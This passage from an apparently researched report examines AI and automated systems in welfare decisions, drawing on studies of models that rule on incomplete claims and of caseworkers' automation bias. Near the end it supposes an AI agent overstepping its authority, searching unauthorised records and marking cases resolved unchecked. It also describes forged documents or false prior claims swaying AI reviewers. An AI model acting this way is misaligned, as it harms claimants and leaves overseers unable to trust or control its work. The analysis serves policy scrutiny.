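| Staff cannot interpret or correct the scores | Yes |
| Recipients do not learn that a model selected them | No, because the city has to tell them |
| Recipients cannot make an effective complaint | Yes, in part |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have cleared | No, because the city has to change the selection |

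The study uses documents about a single city, and its five failures are possible scenarios. The researchers did not measure how often they occur. They also tried one existing explanation method on Rotterdam's model, and it produced advice that involved changing up to 70 variables, which no welfare recipient could follow. A language model might phrase the advice better, but recipients still could not change variables such as their age.

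The old cases are also a small and unusual sample of ten programmes, most of them known because something went wrong, and their technology was crude. Even the most obvious lesson, that agencies should not treat silence as proof, could matter less if software found most of the evidence without asking anyone. HMRC's pilot, which checked wage records first, showed that this can work.

HMRC, however, already had the wage check and removed it, and Australian officials already had the legal warning and did not act on it. More capable software would have helped in those cases only if it had also been harder to overrule. Michigan is a better example for the optimists, because nobody seems to have understood the data fault in time, and software that detected missing records could have flagged the problem.

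The most promising design lets software approve claims but never refuse them or accuse claimants. A wrong approval can still hurt someone later, when the agency discovers the overpayment and wants it back. But the person has had the money in the meantime, and the agency has to find evidence before it can reclaim it.

### Judging claims with facts missing

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether language models can recognise when they lack the information to decide an unemployment claim. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them access to its staff training material. Of the 250 questions they wrote, 56 per cent lacked between one and four facts needed for a decision. The right answer to those questions was that the claim could not be decided yet.

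In one scenario, an employer cuts a worker's pay from US$35 to US$25 an hour and the worker quits. Whether he can claim benefits depends on facts an adjudicator would ask about before ruling, such as whether the cut applied to everyone and whether he objected.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's NotebookLM all received the same Colorado rules and guidance. With complete facts, they were right 84 to 90 per cent of the time. When facts were missing, they correctly withheld a decision in only 15 per cent of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly found the claimant ineligible in 68 per cent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

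Robodebt and MiDAS made the same mistake, but this software could read the law. Explicit instructions to hold back if facts were missing raised GPT 5.2's score from 30 to 90 per cent on incomplete cases but lowered it from 85 to 68 per cent on complete ones, because it then held back too often.

The researchers got better results by splitting the work. Their method, SPEC, has one model list the facts the rules require, another compare the list with the case, and a third review the comparison. The software gives a decision only if no important fact is missing. SPEC was right 89 per cent of the time on both kinds of case. When one model did both the comparison and the review, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70 per cent.

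SPEC in effect enforces the constraint that Robodebt lacked, but it creates more work for staff. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive and 2,000 of them lack a deciding fact. At the average rate of the unassisted models, the software would send 300 of those 2,000 to staff for enquiries and decide the other 1,700 too early. With SPEC, it would send 1,780 to staff and decide 220 too early. The agency would have to fund almost six times as many enquiries, and the Australian department had cut enquiries to meet its savings forecast.

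The test is limited because the researchers removed facts from tidy scenarios, while real files contain vague or contradictory statements. Newer models may also do better, although Afane and colleagues cite research in which larger models were no better at declining to answer. The 15 per cent average is good evidence that an agency should not assume a model has this ability, but it does not predict the error rate of a system in use.

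Using one program to check another can also fail. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied AI agents that judge the quality of work and can inspect the evidence themselves. A false claim from an earlier screening could still change an agent's verdict. The study did not concern benefits, but a welfare agency might well pass a risk model's fraud flag to an agent that reviews the file. If the flag influences how the agent reads the evidence, the second check is not independent of the first.

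Vals AI's undated *public benefits bench* tests AI models on questions about benefit applications, appeals, overpayments and fraud investigations. The company concluded that the models were not accurate enough to trust at any stage.

### Do officials catch the mistakes?

Governments often answer concerns like these by promising that a person will make the final decision. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that shows what a person might add. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

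Caseworkers answered 49 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 76 per cent with a chatbot that was right at least 96 per cent of the time. On the hardest questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22 to 68 per cent. These gains are the best evidence here for giving staff such tools.

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot did the most damage on easy questions. Most caseworkers would have answered these correctly alone, but a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. They could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, since the correlation between its real accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04. They reported following its suggestions about 70 per cent of the time, and how often they agreed with it did not change noticeably with its quality.

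If officials followed wrong accusations at the same rate, a human check would remove about 30 per cent of them, leaving about 700 of every 1,000 to reach people. That reduction would not make up for a tenfold increase in decisions. The 30 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because it covers good and bad advice together. Another limitation is that the participants advised clients and had no power to refuse a claim. Officials who specialise in one benefit may also know the rules better.

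Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it persists with AI tools, for example in medical diagnosis, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Agencies can therefore influence it. For example, an official who must write down the evidence for a refusal probably checks more than one who clicks "confirm".

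Green's review of 41 oversight policies, which Dedyaev summarises, likewise found that human checks often achieved little. Dobbe relays a warning that human oversight can become a rubber stamp for harmful systems, with the blame falling on frontline staff who have little power over them. Denmark is a partial counterexample, since its caseworkers rejected 43 per cent of the cases that came from data matching in 2018. But they were deciding whether to open an investigation, and could reject a case without proving the computer wrong.

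Afane and colleagues suggest helping reviewers by having software report which evidence is missing. If it reports that it has found no evidence of earnings in March, an official knows what to look for, whereas a confident recommendation to refuse gives the official much less to check. These tools also help only if caseworkers use them. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week trial in which caseworkers tended to use their chatbot less over time.

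### Rules that start in December 2027

The Swedish human rights institute thinks the proposed selection models could count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. An authority would then have to assess a model's effects on fundamental rights, including social security and the rights of older and disabled people, before using it. The institute criticised the inquiry for not analysing this duty and wants penalties for authorities that skip the assessment.

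The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the first will now apply from 2 December 2027 and others from August 2028. A system that started in January 2026 could run for 23 months before the first duties apply, compared with the 22 months in which MiDAS made automatic findings.

Data protection and equality law apply to authorities in the meantime, and the Dutch court stopped SyRI on human rights grounds before the AI Act existed. The Swedish agency also cited the Act when it withdrew its risk profile. A law can change behaviour before its duties begin, although postponing them probably weakens that effect.

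The American rules show that outside correction can be fast. Massachusetts and other states sued over the federal Medicaid rule in June 2026, the month it came out. A district court ruled four months later, in October, before most states had to apply the requirement. KFF describes the ruling as easing the burden of proof for people who claim to be medically frail. But states have lawyers and a budget for litigation, and the next error may affect only individual enrollees.

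On 13 November 2026 the federal government also gave states an optional grace period until 30 June 2027. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reports that states can use it to test and improve their systems without denying or ending coverage for people who do not comply. States still have to check people and send notices. A state could count how many eligible people it would have removed, and fix the procedure before anyone lost their insurance.

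### What the old cases cannot predict

The programmes in the comparison followed fixed instructions or calculated scores for people to act on. An AI agent can choose its own steps and may take some that nobody authorised. An agent told to close a thousand cases might contact a claimant's landlord, search records it had no permission to use, or mark cases as resolved without checking them. The ten cases include no example of this and no estimate of how often it would happen. They show only that a faulty process can run for years when its results look like savings. Apparent savings would also delay the discovery of an agent that broke the rules.

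Shared software is another difference. Each old system belonged to one agency, so its faults did not spread to others. Thirty states plan to keep their existing Medicaid contractors, according to Stanford Health Policy, and 16 of them use one company whose earlier eligibility systems made errors that prompted complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. If several states use the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once. States might also find the fault sooner, because they could compare results with their neighbours.

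The cases also do not show how people would try to manipulate language models. Robodebt used a fixed formula that a fraudster could not change with a persuasive claim. But if a false screening claim can sway an AI judge, a forged note saying that an employer has confirmed the hours might sway software that reads applications. Agencies that found such tricks would probably become more suspicious of all documents, including genuine ones.

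### Forecasts that could prove wrong

If the argument for transfer is right, these forecasts should mostly come true. The probabilities are judgments based on a small number of cases.

1. More than half of the people who lose Medicaid under the work rules by the end of 2027 will have met the rule or qualified for an exemption (75 per cent). Surveys of people who lost coverage could test this. Nebraska began enforcing the rules in May 2026, and Montana began removing people in October, so the first evidence should come from there.
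2. States that confirm more people from existing records will lose fewer eligible people, whatever software they use to read documents (80 per cent). The forecast fails if states with AI document readers do just as well while asking as many people for proof.
3. Fewer than ten states will publish how many eligible people they would have removed during the grace period (85 per cent). The sign to look for is a published count by the end of 2027. Ten or more such counts would be good evidence that agencies have learned to measure their errors before they cause harm.
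4. If Sweden adopts the selection proposal, the first figures on how often the new models flag innocent people in different groups will come from an inspector, a regulator or journalists (80 per cent). The agency could prove this wrong by publishing the figures itself.
5. When a benefits agency secretly adds known errors to the recommendations its staff review, the staff will let at least half of them through (65 per cent). Any agency could run this test within a few weeks, and a published result would be much better evidence than a promise of human oversight.
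6. If an automated system that uses a language model falsely accuses more than 10,000 benefit recipients before 2031, most of the errors will come from missing evidence that the agency counted against people, and fewer from documents the software misread (70 per cent). An official breakdown of why the agency reversed its decisions, like the one Michigan published, would settle the question. If misread or invented facts turned out to be the main cause, the old cases would have been a poor guide to the new technology.
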